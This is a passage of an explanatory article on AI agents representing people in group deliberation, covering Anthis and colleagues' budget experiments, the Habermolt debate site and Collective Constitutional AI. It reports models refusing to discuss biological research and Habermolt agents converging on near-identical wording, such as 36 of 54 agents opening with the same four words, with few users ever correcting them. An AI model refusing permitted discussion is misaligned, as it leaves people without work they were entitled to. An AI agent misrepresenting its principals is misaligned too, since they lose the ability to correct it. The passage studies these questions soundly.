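To force some disagreement, Anthis and colleagues gave the agents a fixed budget to divide among four priorities, such as four approaches to AI and privacy. They started 6,000 discussions and kept 5,947, losing the rest because models refused to discuss biological research. They measured a persona's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one it wanted:

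similarity = 100 − ½ Σ |persona's share − group's share|

The sum covers the four priorities, with shares in percentage points. If a persona prefers shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the absolute differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

Agents had more influence if their personas included instructions to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact percentages. Agents that spoke later in a round also had more influence, as did those that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those on Mistral Large had the least. Instructions to be more or less analytical made no difference.

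In a repeat with 6,000 discussions among Google models only, the final budget was 75.0% similar to a persona's wishes if it had taken part, and 68.8% if it had not. Representation was therefore worth about 6.2 points. The effects in that repeat were large by comparison:

| Change | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 points |
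| Stating exact percentages | 2.5 points |
| Stating exaggerated percentages | 2.1 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Most influential Google model instead of least | 1.3 points |

The top two figures assume that the effect is the same at every step of the scale. If it is, someone who knew to ask for long messages could gain extra influence equal to more than half of what representation itself provides. The organised few who dominate ordinary consultations would probably discover this first. A system could fix message lengths and rotate the speaking order, though Anthis and colleagues have not yet tested these remedies.

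### What 746 participants thought

In the final experiment, 746 Americans recruited online each tried three ways of setting an AI safety budget, in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 when participants joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent took their place and 6.1 when the single model wrote the budget. Most participants preferred to take part themselves.

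Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and taking part, and 82% of the fairness gap. The first figure depends on which of the study's measures one uses. These are the advantages over the single model, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Agent | Taking part | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
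| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |

The fairness result is the strongest, because the remaining difference between agents and taking part could be due to chance. But "taking part" here meant talking to four AI programs, so the study doesn't show how agents compare with a meeting of citizens. When the researchers asked participants to imagine a discussion with other people, they split 50–50 between that and the agents. No real budget depended on the outcome, and people might judge a process more harshly after they have lost something because of it.

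Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented them accurately. When Anthis and colleagues adjusted for these judgements, the gap in satisfaction between being represented by an agent and taking part directly hardly changed. Participants apparently valued something about taking part that an accurate representative could not supply. One complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", though others found it hard to keep up with the AI agents and were glad of the help.

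Participants also changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 points after taking part and 13.9 after using an agent, a small but real difference. Some of the change in each case is ordinary inconsistency, since people asked twice to divide 100 points seldom give the same answer.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also discuss secret information that a government can't share with the public. Their experiment did not test this. Such secrecy would remove much of what distinguishes an agent from an invented persona, because a principal can't correct her agent if she can't know what it was told or what it said in reply.

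### Habermolt and the problem of supervision

Most people may not correct their agents even when they can. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where agents interview users, keep notes on their views, and then debate without them. The agents propose statements and rank one another's, and the site publishes the winning statement. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points out an action that may misrepresent them. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one.

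The other 83 may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. They had reason to look. Low and colleagues scored how similar in meaning the opinions within each debate were, with higher scores for closer texts. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those based on an interview about the specific topic averaged 0.649. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through one may have more distinctive views to begin with. But in one debate, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is", and that wording is unlikely to have come from 36 different users.

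The same pressure towards agreement affected the final statements. The statements most agents could accept tended to be too vague for a policymaker to act on. Low and colleagues also leave open whether a debate can change the minds of users who are absent from it.

### People writing the rules themselves

In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, people did the work that Habermolt gives to agents. About 1,000 Americans used the website Polis to propose short rules for how an AI model should behave and to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's proposals. Anthropic then turned the statements with broad support into written principles and trained an experimental model on them.

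Like a simulated public, the project produced percentages for and against each statement. It also let a participant propose a rule that nobody at the company had considered, and let the others vote it down. Participants could check whether the final principles reflected their views by comparing them with votes they remembered casting.

Collective Constitutional AI gave participants much less power than the word "constitution" suggests. Anthropic decided which statements to remove, how to turn the rest into training material, and what to do with the finished model. Participants who objected to any of this could not invoke the Gunning principles.
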